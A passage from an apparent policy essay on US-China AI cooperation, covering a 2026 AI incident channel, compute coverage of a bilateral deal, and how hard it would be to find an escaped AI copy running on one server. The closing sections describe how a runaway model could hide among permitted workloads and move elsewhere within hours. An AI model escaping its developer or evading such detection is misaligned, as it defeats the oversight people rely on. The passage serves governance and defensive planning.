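It is much weaker for a training run that might produce a dangerous system but could also put China ahead. Xi's speech states a principle but doesn't commit China to stopping such a run. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster posted that the two sides should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. If Washington asked Beijing to halt its most advanced training run, Chinese officials would have an obvious reason to treat the request as an attempt to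 compete. Americans would suspect the same of a Chinese request.

### How much computing two governments could cover

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the two countries received about 82% of the computing power added since 2022. The remaining 18% is almost twice China's share, so an agreement limited to the two countries would leave out a lot of hardware.

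Scher and colleagues expect a deal limited to the two countries to fail within perhaps a couple of years, when the next closest developer catches up. They think the two countries could bring in almost every other country by offering access to computing for permitted uses and threatening sanctions. This is plausible because most other countries depend on imported chips, and American companies run many of the largest data centres outside the United States. But the researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

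The two governments have agreed to something much more modest. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, after the September 2026 summit in Washington, both announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

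Either government could use the channel to warn the other, but nothing in the announcements lets either one inspect or shut down a data centre in the other country. Unofficial talks may help them prepare to go further. Chinese and American experts have continued to meet to discuss loss of control and AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

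### Finding one running copy

An AI system that has escaped its developer can run without a training cluster and may fit on a single eight-chip server. The world's AI chips, equivalent to roughly 44 million H100s, would fill about 5.5 million such servers. Measuring electricity use or counting chips would not reveal an unauthorised copy running on one of them.

Limits on training don't help much either, because inference can go on for months without changing the model. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would bring AI chips into monitored facilities and check whether they were being used for training or inference. It would still allow the use of existing models, so inspectors would have to tell a forbidden copy from millions of permitted ones. At present, investigators would have to start with a victim's report, an unusual payment or suspicious network traffic, then ask the operator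 for its records.

Small AI workloads are hard to detect in any country. The United States doesn't monitor every small server rental in Virginia, nor does the Netherlands in Amsterdam. Chinese-run data centres add the most difficulty after someone has found the workload. An American cloud company might close the account the same day, but a warning about a server in Ningxia might have to pass through two governments before it reached the operator.

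The delay matters because even a very large model can be sent over an ordinary 1-gigabit line within hours, so an operator warned the next day may act after the copy has moved elsewhere. Before the September talks, Reuters reported an American proposal that AI companies in the two countries police themselves and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress considers self-policing inadequate, and it probably is for dangerous training runs, which a company may not want to stop. But for a runaway copy, direct contact between companies could be faster than any government channel, provided that each company's staff are allowed to act on a warning from the other country.
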